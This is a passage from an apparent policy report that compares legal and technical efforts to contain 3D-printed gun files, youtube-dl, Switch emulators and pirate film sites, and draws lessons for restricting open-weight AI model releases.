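The full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in an order dated 10 April 2026 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company and the foundation petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the court requested a response on 24 September (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, docket in *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December, the justices had not said whether they would hear the case. They reject most petitions, including many for which they have requested a response. The statute remains in force while the petition is pending.

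Other courts have started to use the new test. Blackman and Flores report that in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*, a federal court in Florida adopted it within about two weeks and denied temporary relief because the filings lacked the facts the test requires.

California has sued The Gatalog, a group that publishes printable-gun designs, over its files. A headline carried with *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (Crump, 2026) mentions the suit, and the gun-rights outlet Bearing Arms (2026) describes California's targets as gun owners "who live thousands of miles away". If that description is right, the state is trying to change what publishers do outside its borders, which New Jersey's letter achieved only in part. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants and would not remove the copies other people hold.

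### Would model weights count as speech?

None of these rulings dealt with AI models, so applying them to weights requires an analogy. Weights are long lists of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically after a developer chooses the training data, model design and training method. A release usually also includes documentation and ordinary source code, which are much easier to claim as protected speech than the weights are.

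Under *Bernstein*, a developer would need evidence that specialists use weights to convey ideas to each other. Nobody reads weights the way a cryptographer reads source code, so they look more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit took no position. But researchers do download weights to study how a model works and to check its developer's claims, which resembles the peer review that persuaded the court.

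The test in *Junger* is easier to meet, because code qualifies if programmers can exchange ideas through it. But the ruling's comparison of code to a musical score is strained when applied to model weights. A trained musician can read a score and imagine the tune, while even the people who built a model generally can't tell what it will do by looking at its weights. *Junger* was also about source code, and a court could decline to extend it to weights.

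Developers would probably have their best chance of First Amendment coverage under *Corley*, which protects what programmers share with each other whether or not it is human-readable. A court would then apply intermediate scrutiny to the restriction, as it did in *2600*'s case. The government could argue that it was restricting weights because of what they make a computer do, such as produce sexual images of children, and not because of any idea in them. But DeCSS had essentially one function, while a general-purpose model also helps millions of people write, translate and program. A ban on its weights would burden far more lawful expression than the DeCSS order did, and a court might well find it too broad. That argument would not protect a derivative model that someone had trained for a single abusive purpose.

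The Third Circuit's test is the least favourable to weights. Weights are loaded into a machine to perform tasks, and most people download them for that purpose. Krause's remark about charts also applies, because users rely on a model's output much as pilots rely on a chart. To get past the first step, a developer would have to explain in detail what it meant to communicate and to whom. A research laboratory that publishes weights with a paper so that others can test its findings could make a reasonable attempt, but an anonymous account that reposts a model with its safeguards removed would find it much harder.

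Another argument for coverage does not depend on anyone reading the weights. Blackman and Flores quote a 2024 opinion in a social media case, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an algorithm may "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice". A developer decides what its model should refuse, what tone it should take and how it should handle disputed subjects, and it could claim that the weights carry out those decisions. But in the same opinion Barrett also asked whether a person has really made an expressive choice when a company leaves the judgment to an AI tool. The argument weakens as a model's answers move further from anything its developer chose or foresaw.

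*Bunner* does not help a developer that published its weights on purpose, because the developer has no secret left to protect. It could help a company whose unreleased weights leaked and appeared briefly on an obscure site, since the company might still persuade a court that they were secret.

### Government orders and private decisions

The First Amendment restricts governments, including courts when they issue orders, but not private companies. A developer can take down its own model, and a host such as Hugging Face can remove someone else's, without showing that the weights aren't speech. The uploader may have a complaint under the host's terms of service but not under the Constitution. Private removal is therefore far quicker than government-ordered removal. A cooperative host can act the same day, whereas New Jersey was still defending its 2018 measures in late 2026.

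The two can overlap when officials pressure a host. Blackman and Flores say that New Jersey's attorney general, after sending his letter in 2018, urged Defense Distributed's internet providers to drop the company. Officials may make such requests, but in a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that they may not coerce private businesses in order to suppress views the government dislikes. A host that removes a model after a threat may therefore be carrying out a government restriction. If a state ordered every host to delete a model, then even if the developer consented, people who wanted to download or repost it could challenge the order themselves, or a group could sue on their behalf, as the Second Amendment Foundation did for its members.

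Such measures can also fail on grounds other than free speech. The State Department's 2018 exception for gun files failed on administrative-law grounds, and the Fifth Circuit later rejected sanctions on the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash because of the wording of the sanctions statute.

All of this is American law, which protects speech more strongly than most countries' laws do. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows restrictions on expression that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety and preventing crime. A European government might therefore find it easier to ban a set of weights, though American law would still govern a copy on an American server.

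## youtube-dl and other projects removed from GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers store code, can remove a project without a court order. In October 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, and restored it 24 days later. In 2024 it removed more than 8,000 copies of Yuzu, a program for playing Nintendo Switch games on other machines. Copies of both programs survived elsewhere. The developers of youtube-dl kept working on it, but Nintendo had stopped Yuzu's developers from working on theirs.

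Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its code, history of changes, bug reports and proposed fixes. Anyone can make a fork, a copy of the project that other people can keep developing. If a project loses its repository, its developers lose the place where they work on it together, and users lose a page where they can download it.

### The record industry's notice

youtube-dl dates from 2006. EFF's *Takedown of the youtube-dl Repository* (2020), a letter to GitHub on behalf of the program's maintainers, lists some lawful uses. Journalists and human rights groups save eyewitness videos with it, for example, and teachers save material for class. It can also save music from YouTube. According to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Takes Down Popular Open Source YouTube-DL Software*, the music industry regarded copying from streaming sites as its biggest piracy threat.

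On 23 October 2020 GitHub published a notice from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the American record companies' trade body, demanding the removal of youtube-dl and all its forks. The forum thread *youtube-dl removed from GitHub due to DMCA* reproduces the text. The RIAA named 17 forks as a "representative sample" and complained that the code used songs by Taylor Swift, Justin Timberlake and Icona Pop as examples of what to download. It also claimed that youtube-dl broke section 1201, the ban on supplying tools for getting around digital locks.

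The section 1201 claim mattered more, because youtube-dl contained none of the record companies' music. But section 512 does not cover such claims. John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, noted that the letter wasn't exactly a DMCA takedown notice, according to Engadget's *GitHub takes down YouTube video download tools after an RIAA notice*. EFF warned that treating it as one would make it extremely easy to remove software just because people could use it to infringe copyright.

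GitHub removed the main repository and several forks, but the program remained easy to get because the project's website stayed up and offered a recent version. The Freedom of the Press Foundation saw the greater danger as being to the software's future, because the project had lost its development hub and faced the threat of legal action. Techdirt's *GitHub, EFF Push Back Against RIAA, Reinstate Youtube-dl Repository* (2020) reported that some developers said the RIAA had threatened them directly. The project's website stopped linking to the page that listed the developers' names.

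Angry users reposted the code. Techzine's *GitHub threatens to ban users uploading YouTube-dl copies* loosely estimated their number at "dozens or hundreds". One of them exploited a bug to place a copy in the repository where GitHub publishes its takedown notices. GitHub's lawyer warned that people who reposted the same material could lose their accounts, according to Slashdot's *GitHub Warns Users Reposting YouTube-DL They Could Be Banned* (2020). Meanwhile, GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, joined the developers' chat channel and offered to help them get the project back.

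### Does youtube-dl break a lock?

When someone plays certain videos, YouTube sends their browser a small JavaScript program. The program calculates a number, which YouTube calls a signature, and the browser includes it in its request for the video. The RIAA calls this mechanism a "rolling cipher". youtube-dl runs the same program and sends the same number, but it can then save the video.

The RIAA argued that the cipher controls access to the recordings and that youtube-dl gets past it, contrary to YouTube's terms of service. It relied on a 2017 decision about a similar service, in which the Hamburg Regional Court found the cipher to be an effective protection measure under German law. The RIAA described that law as "materially identical" to section 1201.

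EFF replied that there was no technical protection to circumvent. YouTube does not encrypt these videos, and it sends the JavaScript program to anyone who requests a video. EFF compared this to a door with the password written on it in a foreign language. It cited a 2020 US appeals court ruling that using a publicly available password is not circumvention, and contrasted YouTube's system with DVD encryption, which requires a licensed player with secret keys. EFF also argued that the signature does nothing to prevent copying, because any program that can run JavaScript can obtain the video, whether or not it saves a copy.

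EFF's argument seems stronger under American law, because it is hard to say that a program bypasses YouTube's instructions when it follows them exactly as a browser does. But YouTube provides those instructions so that people can watch a video, and most viewers couldn't save a copy without special software. The underlying dispute was whether a measure has to stop a competent programmer or only an ordinary viewer. No American court settled this, because GitHub made the decision itself.

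### Reinstatement and GitHub's new review

GitHub first restored a fork whose owner had changed the code in response to the notice. EFF sent its letter on 15 November, and GitHub restored the main project the next day. The maintainers had agreed to replace the tests that mentioned commercial songs, although EFF argued the tests were lawful. Friedman had earlier suggested youtube-dl might have to return without the code that handled the cipher, according to Slashdot's *RIAA's YouTube-DL Takedown Ticks Off Developers and GitHub's CEO*. The restored version kept all its functions.

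GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2020) announced a new procedure for section 1201 claims:

- Technical experts check whether the project actually circumvents a protection measure in the way the complaint describes.
- Lawyers check that the claim does not go beyond the statute.
- If the claim is ambiguous, the project stays up.
- If the claim looks valid, GitHub contacts the owner, and tries again if there is no answer, before removing anything.
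- After a removal, owners can still export their bug reports and other project records where the law allows.

GitHub also promised $1 million for a fund to help developers defend themselves against unjustified section 1201 claims. It could give circumvention claims this much attention partly because they made up less than 2 percent of the takedowns it processed. The chance to respond before removal is probably the most useful change for maintainers, since section 1201 provides no counter-notice.

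### The German case against the web host

The record companies Sony, Warner and Universal then sued Uberspace, the German company that hosted youtube-dl's website, and won in the Hamburg Regional Court in 2023. According to *Youtube-dl Site Goes Offline as Hosting Provider Enforces Court-Ordered Ban*, Uberspace's owner, Jonas Pasche, told TorrentFreak that he would face a €250,000 fine or jail if he kept the site up. He took it down that summer.

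On 21 November 2024 Hamburg's higher regional court rejected his appeal. According to heise online's *Hamburg Higher Regional Court*, the court judged the cipher by what an average user could do, and found that such a user could not easily download the soundtrack of a music video. EFF had criticised the same reasoning in the 2017 decision. TorrentFreak's *Court Rejects Appeal of Youtube-dl Hosting Provider ‘Uberspace’* reported that Pasche was considering a further appeal.

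By then youtube-dl's developers had moved the website to GitHub, with much the same pages as before. They had lost a host because of the lawsuit, but the program had remained available. The lawsuit may still affect other German hosts. Pasche predicted that companies like his would drop customers after a complaint, without waiting for a court ruling, even when the customer might have done nothing illegal.

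### yt-dlp and YouTube's own defences

Many users have since moved to yt-dlp, a fork of youtube-dl whose maintainers update it more often than the original. The takedown probably doesn't explain the move, because GitHub restored youtube-dl before yt-dlp's first release in January 2021.

Frequent updates matter because YouTube keeps changing the code it sends to browsers, and a change can stop downloads until somebody adapts the tool. In late 2025, yt-dlp's maintainers told users they would need separate software to run JavaScript, because the tool's built-in method could no longer keep up with YouTube. This added a step for users, though not a very hard one.

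YouTube can also refuse requests. *youtube-dl vs. RIAA* quotes a person who described YouTube blocking any internet address that sent too many requests, with larger purges several times a week or even daily. These blocks should mainly hurt websites that download videos for thousands of visitors, because someone saving a few videos at home sends far fewer requests.

YouTube still controls the servers that every downloader has to contact, so it can make old copies of youtube-dl useless without finding any of them. The film studios lacked this advantage with DVDs.

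### Nintendo and Yuzu

Yuzu was an emulator, a program that let ordinary computers and Android phones run games made for the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo sued the company behind it, Tropic Haze, on 26 February 2024, and they announced a settlement a week later, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary* (2025). Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million. It also closed Yuzu's repositories, websites, chat server and donation page, as Game Developer (2024) reported.

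Nintendo then asked GitHub to remove the copies. In a notice dated 29 April, Nintendo (2024) named 12 repositories and stated that all or most of their forks infringed to the same extent. When a network contains more than 100 repositories, GitHub applies such a claim to every connected fork. It removed 8,535 repositories, according to its note above the published notice.

Nintendo encrypts Switch games, and it argued in its notice that Yuzu existed mainly to decrypt them with unauthorised copies of Nintendo's keys. PC Gamer pointed out that Yuzu did not include the keys and users had to supply them. Nintendo's claim still looks stronger than the RIAA's, because Switch games have real encryption and secret keys, like the DVDs in the DeCSS case, whereas YouTube gives its signature program to everyone. GitHub said that before removing anything, it contacted the owners of the parent repositories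 and offered legal resources to everyone affected. The safeguards it introduced after youtube-dl gave these developers a chance to respond, but GitHub still removed their projects.

No judge has ruled on Nintendo's argument in a case where the defendant contested it. In later notices, Nintendo cited the Yuzu settlement and a default judgment against a streamer who never appeared in court, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nintendo takes down over 400 GitHub repositories for Switch emulators*.

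The other leading Switch emulator, Ryujinx, ended without a lawsuit. Its main developer stopped work in September 2024 after Nintendo offered him an agreement, and Nintendo acquired the project's web addresses that November. More rounds of takedown notices followed.

| Date of notice | Main target | Repositories removed |
|---|---|---:|
| April 2024 | Yuzu | 8,535 |
| February 2025 | Ryujinx (two notices) | 4,351 |
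| August 2026 | Suyu, a Yuzu fork, and others (seven notices) | 401 |
| November 2026 | Software for modified Switch consoles, and Yuzu again | Over 200 |

The November figure comes from *Nintendo’s Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects* (Parker, 2026). The totals may have fallen because fewer people were keeping copies, or because active projects had moved elsewhere. Making a fork takes one click, so many of the 8,535 forks may never have been opened again.

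### What happened to the successors

Suyu appeared soon after Yuzu closed, but Android Authority's *Nintendo just DMCA'd every Switch emulator (again), but it's not over yet* describes it as much less organised than Citron and Eden, two Yuzu forks that emerged in early 2025. If that is right, Nintendo's settlement held back organised development of Yuzu's code for about a year. For the first half of that time, users still had Ryujinx as an active alternative.

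Metroid Prime 4, a major new Nintendo release, was playable on the successor emulators immediately, according to Wccftech's *Nintendo Once Again Brings DMCA Hammer Down on Switch Emulators*. This is the best evidence of the successors' quality, though it covers only one game. It suggests that the new teams could handle at least some games that Yuzu's developers had never worked on, but it doesn't show how well the game ran or how the successors compare with what the original team would have built.

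Emulator developers had also learned not to depend on GitHub. Ryubing, which continues Ryujinx, left GitHub after receiving a notice, Read Only Memo reported. When Nintendo targeted at least 13 emulators in February 2026, Eden's team told users that only its release page was on GitHub, that the source code was on its own server, and that work would continue, according to VGC's *Nintendo issues DMCA takedown on more Switch emulators*.

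Other projects may have fared worse. VGC said that the websites of Citron and MeloNX appeared to have shut down, although Android Authority had just directed readers to Citron's official site. It also warned that removal from GitHub could make emulators harder to find and lead people to sites carrying malware. This would be a problem for casual users, but people who already follow Eden's announcements would barely notice.

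### Stopping the people who maintain a tool

Surviving copies are less of a problem for containment when a tool needs regular updates, because they gradually become less useful if the maintainers stop and nobody replaces them. Legal pressure can make maintainers stop even without a court victory. The developers of Skyline, a Switch emulator for Android, gave up in 2023 because they feared legal trouble, but 29 forks were still on GitHub three years later, when Nintendo had them removed.

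youtube-dl should be especially vulnerable, because a change at YouTube can break every old copy at once. But the RIAA did not stop its maintainers. They kept their website, recovered their repository within a month and later found another host. Even if they had quit, yt-dlp suggests that other programmers were able and willing to take over.

Nintendo did stop the original developers of Yuzu and Ryujinx, and they were hard to replace. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo DMCA Notice Wipes Out 8,535 Yuzu Repos, Mig Switch Also Targeted* noted that writing an emulator takes much rarer skills than running a piracy website, and that emulator developers have few others to hide among. But Nintendo acted late. By the time the developers stopped, almost every Switch game was playable or nearly so on the two emulators, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Goes Nuclear On Switch Emulators With 400+ GitHub Takedowns*.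 Nintendo can't change the cartridges it has already sold, so an old copy of Yuzu can still run the games it ran in 2024. If Nintendo had acted soon after Ryujinx began in 2017, the surviving copies would have been far less useful.

Neither case fully tests the idea. youtube-dl goes out of date quickly, but many people could maintain it. Switch emulators have fewer potential maintainers but stay useful for years without updates. Stopping maintainers would probably work best against a tool that breaks often and that only a few identifiable people can repair.

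Model weights are closer to Yuzu in this respect, because a downloaded model can do the same work next year without an update. It needs software to run it, but many people maintain such software for lawful purposes. Legal pressure on someone who strips the safeguards from models might prevent their next release, but the models they already posted would keep working.

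## Pirate sites: what blocking and shutdowns changed

Researchers know far more about how users respond to the containment of pirated films than of DVD programs, gun files or emulators. Paid browsing panels, like the one behind the British study, let economists follow the same people in the months before and after a pirate site disappears.

Pirate sites come in several kinds. A cyberlocker stores files, including pirated films. A link site has a searchable catalogue of links to cyberlockers but stores no films itself. A torrent site, such as The Pirate Bay, lists the small files that let people copy a film from each other's computers.

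Police can shut a site down by seizing its servers and web address, but they need help from foreign authorities if the servers are abroad. Copyright owners therefore often ask a court to make internet providers block the site instead. Providers usually do this by refusing to look up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns names into network addresses. According to Hughes, writing in Harvard's law and technology journal, courts in dozens of jurisdictions have issued blocking orders. A growing number are "dynamic", meaning copyright owners can add new addresses with very little court procedure.

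### Three rounds of blocking in Britain

Danaher and colleagues compared three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain. In spring 2012, internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, with a reported 3.7 million users. They blocked 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The six providers under the orders served 98 percent of the market.

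For 2014, the researchers had records for each person on the panel from August 2014 to February 2015. For 2012 and 2013, the tracking company withheld individual records, citing privacy concerns. Instead, it sorted people into ten groups of at least 200 by how much they had used the blocked sites, and supplied totals for each group. The results for those years are less certain because ten groups is a small sample. In all three rounds, a "visit" means one continuous session, in which someone might watch one film, download several or find nothing.

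The researchers measured how hard a block hit someone by that person's average monthly visits to the blocked sites over the previous three months. They called this measure treatment intensity. In simplified form, their version of difference-in-differences is:

percentage change in visits = change shared by everyone + β × earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

β is the effect of having made one more monthly visit to the blocked sites before the block. If a block had no effect on Netflix use, for example, heavy and light users of the blocked sites would change their Netflix visits by the same percentage, and β would be zero. The estimates of β were as follows.

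| Visits to | 2012: one site | 2013: 19 sites | 2014: 53 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid legal services | No lasting effect | +1.3% | +1.0% to +1.7% |
| Unblocked torrent sites | +0.2% | No evidence of a fall | −1.2% for all unblocked pirate sites together |
| Unblocked cyberlockers | No clear effect | −1.4% | Included in the figure above |
| VPN sites | +1.1% | +4.5% | No clear effect |

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another computer, often in another country, where the block may not apply.

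Blocking The Pirate Bay alone sent its users to other torrent sites and, apparently, to VPNs, with no lasting increase in legal viewing. The two larger rounds of blocking did increase it. On average, people who had used the blocked sites visited paid services 8 percent more after the 2013 round than they otherwise would have, and 7 to 12 percent more after the 2014 round. The 7 percent figure is for the full panel, including people who joined or left during the study, and the 12 percent figure is for only those who stayed for all seven months.

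These percentages are changes to a small number of visits. After the 2014 blocks, former users of the blocked sites visited paid services only about 2.4 times a month, so the increase amounts to one extra session per person every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues calculate that this adds up to between 0.9 and 1.5 million extra sessions a month across Great Britain. They also estimate that the blocks led to 44,000 to 60,000 more subscribers, equal to 2 or 3 percent of Netflix's growth in the UK that year. This gain is valuable to a film studio, but it is a small part of the move to paid streaming.

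With only ten groups, ordinary significance tests can overstate how certain a result is, so the researchers also ran a stricter test. The 2012 rise in visits to other torrent sites passed it. The 2013 increase in legal use narrowly missed. If the blocks had done nothing, a result that large would still turn up about 8 percent of the time, above the customary limit of 5 percent. The increases in VPN use in 2012 and 2013, and the 2013 fall in cyberlocker visits, could plausibly be due to chance.

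### Heavy users and determined users

The figures for the heaviest users look different in 2012 and 2014. The next table shows their average monthly visits before and after the blocks. These are raw averages, so they also reflect the effects of anything else that changed over the same months.

| Visits to | 2012: heaviest of the ten groups | 2014: people with over 50 monthly visits to the blocked sites |
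|---|---:|---:|
| The blocked sites | 231.2 → 11.7 | 84.7 → 15.6 |
| Other torrent sites | 80.2 → 102.6 | Not separated |
| Other cyberlockers | 15.4 → 12.0 | Not separated |
| All other pirate sites | 95.6 → 114.6 | 179.2 → 62.1 |
| VPN sites | 0.6 → 1.7 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Paid legal services | 2.7 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

The 2012 figures fit the common view that determined users find ways around a block. Visits to other torrent sites rose among the two heaviest groups of users and fell among the other eight, and the heaviest group nearly tripled its visits to VPN sites. Visits to VPN sites were still rare, but they probably understate VPN use, since someone can sign up once and rarely return to the site.

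Even in 2012, the heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only 22 more to other torrent sites. Their piracy may have fallen by much less than this suggests, because they could have downloaded more on each visit or used copies of The Pirate Bay that the researchers had not listed.

After the 2014 blocks, the heaviest users of the blocked sites visited legal services more than three times as often. People who had hardly used those sites also increased their legal visits, from 1.5 to 2.2 a month. Subtracting that increase leaves 1.5 extra visits a month for the heaviest users. There were only 122 people in the heaviest-use group, but the estimate for the whole panel also shows an increase.

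Their visits to unblocked pirate sites fell from 179 to 62, but this drop is much harder to attribute to the 2014 round of blocks because heavier users were already cutting back before November. The researchers tested for this by pretending that the blocks had happened one or two months into the study, when nothing had changed. The false dates still produced apparent effects about half and two-thirds as large as the real estimate. Danaher and colleagues describe these false effects as much smaller than the real one, which seems generous, but they also say they make no claim about the size of the real effect. An earlier version of the research put the fall in visits to pirate sites at 22 percent among all affected users, according to Copyright Evidence's *Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016)*. Some decline is also likely for a statistical reason, since people chosen for unusually heavy use in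 one period tend to use less in the next, even if nobody intervenes.

The increase in legal use is the more reliable result, and it is evidence against treating heavy users as determined ones. Danaher and colleagues considered that the heaviest pirates might be the least willing to pay, but found that they turned to legal services more than lighter users did. How much someone consumes while access is easy does not show how much trouble they will put up with once it becomes hard. A person who watches a pirated film every night has a strong reason to learn to use a VPN, but would also get the most out of a subscription costing £7 to £10 a month.

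People's habits may predict their response to blocking better than the amount they watch. A 2018 draft of the British study, *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking*, reported that the blocks most influenced people who were not yet strongly attached to either legal or pirate channels. If so, a heavy user who had recently discovered piracy could be easier to influence than a light user who had relied on the same site for years.

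### Why blocking more sites might work better

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference between the rounds to the effort of finding a new site and learning to use it. If one site disappears, its users probably already know another. If 19 disappear at once, the alternatives they know may be gone too, and a paid service may seem easier to use than an unfamiliar pirate site.

Fear is another possible explanation, since a large round of blocks might make people think the authorities had become serious about piracy. But fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, and the researchers found that visits fell only at cyberlockers in 2013. Some of the sites blocked that year were link sites, which sent visitors to cyberlockers and not to torrent sites. Losing the links would make films on cyberlockers harder to find without affecting torrent sites, which matches the data.

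The reasoning is good, but it depends on the 2013 fall in cyberlocker visits, which did not pass the stricter significance test. Legal services also improved between rounds. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, four months before the block on The Pirate Bay, and paid streaming was more popular by the later rounds. Since more sites were blocked over the same period, three rounds in one country are too few to separate the two effects.

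A later working paper by some of the same researchers applied the British method to India and Brazil. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reported these results:

- In India, blocking 380 sites in December 2019 raised visits to legal services by 8.1 percent, and blocking another 173 in September 2020 raised them by 3.1 percent. Visits to unblocked pirate sites did not increase significantly.
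- In Brazil, blocking 174 sites in July 2021 raised visits to paid services by 5.2 percent, but it also increased visits to unblocked pirate sites.

Blocking many sites at once increased legal viewing in all three countries. In Brazil, it also pushed people towards other pirate sites. Presumably some users paid while others looked for a new site, and some may have done both.

### Removing the films or removing the links

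Closing a site can have a larger effect than blocking it, depending on what it held. Megaupload was a cyberlocker with more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, and many link sites depended on it. When the authorities closed it in January 2012, the files became unavailable and links to them stopped working. Studies summarised by Danaher and colleagues found that digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent. Cinema takings rose for large films but fell for smaller ones, perhaps because pirates had been recommending the smaller films to others.

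The closure also frightened other suppliers. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) reports that within days, two competing cyberlockers, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting users download files uploaded by others, and many other cyberlockers followed. Some of the increase in film revenue may have come from those decisions rather than from the loss of Megaupload itself.

Aguiar and colleagues studied the closure of Kino.to, a German link site that police shut in June 2011. Its catalogue of links disappeared, but the films stayed on the cyberlockers. The researchers had browsing records for 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain. This gave them a comparison group outside Germany, whereas the British study had no comparison group outside Britain.

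After Kino.to was shut down, German visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 percent relative to the other countries. Visits by people who had used Kino.to fell by about 27 percent, a modest drop given that the site had 79 percent of the market. Its users moved to existing rivals and to new sites. Over the next six months, the market split roughly into thirds between the site that had been second-largest, a new site called KinoX.to, and 17 smaller sites combined. The researchers found little sign that people watched more films legally, and they warned that the next closure might cost more and achieve less because no single site dominated the market any longer.

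They also measured a form of the Streisand effect. People who had never used Kino.to but clicked on news stories about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent. Most of that increase followed articles that named other pirate sites or suggested that people who only streamed films would face no legal consequences. People who click on such stories may already be curious about piracy, so the articles may not have caused the whole increase. Across everyone who had not used Kino.to, visits rose by only 0.8 percent. Still, the link to particular kinds of article is better evidence of a Streisand effect than anything available for DeCSS.

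The closure of another link site, MegafilmesHD in Brazil, had a more mixed result than the closures of Kino.to and Megaupload, which together suggest that removing films helps and removing links does not. MegafilmesHD received about 60 million visits a month and catalogued some 150,000 links, nearly all to films made, dubbed or subtitled in Portuguese. On 18 November 2015, federal police raided the places where it kept its servers. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, followed 2,557 Brazilian internet users for the three months before and the three months after the raid.

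They estimate that the raid led the site's former users to make 20 percent more visits to other link sites and spend 61 percent more time on them. The estimated increases for Netflix were 6 percent in visits and 11 percent in time. They found no significant shift to cyberlockers or torrent sites. By the third month, the estimated effect on visits to other link sites was less than half what it had been in the first, perhaps because people tried several replacements before settling on one.

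The loss of one link site can therefore increase legal viewing if enough people depended on it. Four in ten people on the Brazilian panel had used MegafilmesHD, while only 17 percent of the German panel had used Kino.to. MegafilmesHD was also unusually convenient for Portuguese speakers, which made it harder to replace. Whether legal viewing increases probably depends less on the number of sites closed than on how much worse the remaining options are, so closing one excellent site may have more effect than blocking dozens of obscure ones.

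Repeatedly removing pirated copies may also work, even without shutting down a major site. Danaher and colleagues cite a study of a private company that searched for pirated e-books, made websites take them down and had search engines delist them. Sales of the affected titles rose 15 percent.

### The role of a legal alternative

The Brazilian researchers also looked at who moved to other pirate sites and who to Netflix. Women moved to other pirate sites less than men did. They also seemed more likely to increase their Netflix use, but that difference was not statistically significant. Professionals moved to other pirate sites more than people in other classes, and city dwellers may have done so too. Unemployed people were less likely to move to other pirate sites, but they also increased their Netflix use less. Students increased their Netflix use less as well, though the evidence for this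 was weak. Age made no clear difference.

Danaher, Hersh and Smith suggest that educated people find a new pirate site more easily, while people with little money are less able to replace piracy with a subscription. If so, some people kept pirating because they had the skills to switch sites easily, not because they were especially determined. Some of those who stopped couldn't afford to become customers.

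These comparisons are tentative. The researchers tested eight personal characteristics against pirate use and Netflix use, each measured in two ways. With that many tests, a few will look significant by chance, and the paper does not correct for this. Only about 8 percent of the panel were students and 10 percent were unemployed, so those comparisons include only roughly two hundred people.

A study of household internet use found that when pirate sites are blocked, a fall in piracy and a rise in legal viewing don't always occur together. Supporters of blocking often say it has both effects. Fredenslund, Giannini and Marks make that case in a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. They come from a Danish rightsholders' group, the Italian communications regulator and an industry coalition.

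*Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks* (Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2024) uses anonymous records supplied by a large telecommunications company in a country where internet providers blocked batches of pirate sites without a court order. TorrentFreak, which covered an earlier version in *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, guessed that the country was Portugal. The records covered a random sample of 100,000 subscribers and included their internet traffic, television viewing and spending on films. They also made it possible to identify households that used BitTorrent, the file-sharing system behind torrent sites.

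After the blocks, traffic fell among households that had used BitTorrent, with no noticeable rebound, and fewer households used BitTorrent. Reis and colleagues found no significant change in the paid legal services they could observe, only a slight increase in television viewing. TorrentFreak put that increase at 2.5 minutes and noted that Netflix and similar services were not widely available in the country at the time. Many households seem to have used BitTorrent less without buying anything instead.

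Piracy may have fallen less than it appeared to. Uploads fell more than downloads, which could mean that people had switched from BitTorrent to pirate streaming sites, where viewers don't upload anything. Google searches for VPNs and other ways around the blocks also rose sharply, then returned to normal after a few months. By then, as TorrentFreak pointed out, most persistent pirates would have learned how to get around the blocks.

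An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of DNS Blocks on Digital Piracy Activity* (Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2017), reported that districts with more of those searches kept more BitTorrent users after the blocks, and that the blocks reduced piracy less in homes with teenagers. Both versions report the fall in traffic, but only the earlier one reports an increase in some legal alternatives, so the result on legal viewing depends on choices in the analysis that the summaries don't explain.

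A film studio wants people who stop pirating to move to a legal alternative, but a government trying to reduce harm may be content if they just stop. Someone who uses a downloaded open-weight model for ordinary writing could easily switch to a hosted service. A person who uses one to make sexual images of children has no lawful service to switch to, so the shift to legal services seen in Britain has no equivalent for them.

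### How long the effects last

The British and MegafilmesHD studies each follow people for only three months after an intervention. That is long enough to see whether someone tries a new site or takes out a subscription, but not whether they keep using it. Danaher and colleagues acknowledge that legal viewing could decline again as people find other pirate sites and come to trust them.

There are some signs that people return to piracy after a crackdown. TorrentFreak mentions research that found only short-lived effects from the Kino.to closure, and an Italian study of more than two dozen sites that also found a return to piracy. A Swedish law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales for about six months, but sales returned to normal as enforcement slackened. In the household study, however, BitTorrent use kept declining in the months after the blocks, although those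 households may have been pirating in ways the data didn't capture.

Longer studies are difficult because people leave the panels. Brett Danaher, the economist who led the British research, told TorrentFreak that the number of people available "shrinks exponentially" as he asks companies for longer records. This gap in the evidence will probably remain for some time.

The film industry also helps fund much of this research. The British, Indian and Brazilian studies came from a Carnegie Mellon University programme that has received gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the American film studios' trade body, since 2012. The gifts total several million dollars and recently amounted to $1 million a year. The researchers say they work without outside control, and Danaher says the programme guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. They did publish the unfavourable result for The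 Pirate Bay, which counts in their favour. But the India and Brazil paper reuses the group's own method and has not gone through peer review, so it is not an independent check on the British findings. A replication by researchers with no industry support would be more valuable than another study by the same group.

### Blocking the wrong sites

Overblocking happens when an order aimed at one site cuts off others. The risk is greatest when providers block a site's IP address (its numerical network address) instead of its name, because thousands of unrelated sites can share one address. In 2013 Australia's financial regulator tried to block a site promoting investment scams and also cut off the Melbourne Free University's site. The regulator told a Senate hearing that it had not known other sites shared the address. CircleID's *Thoughts on the Open Internet* (2015) reports that more than 1,200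 sites were involved.

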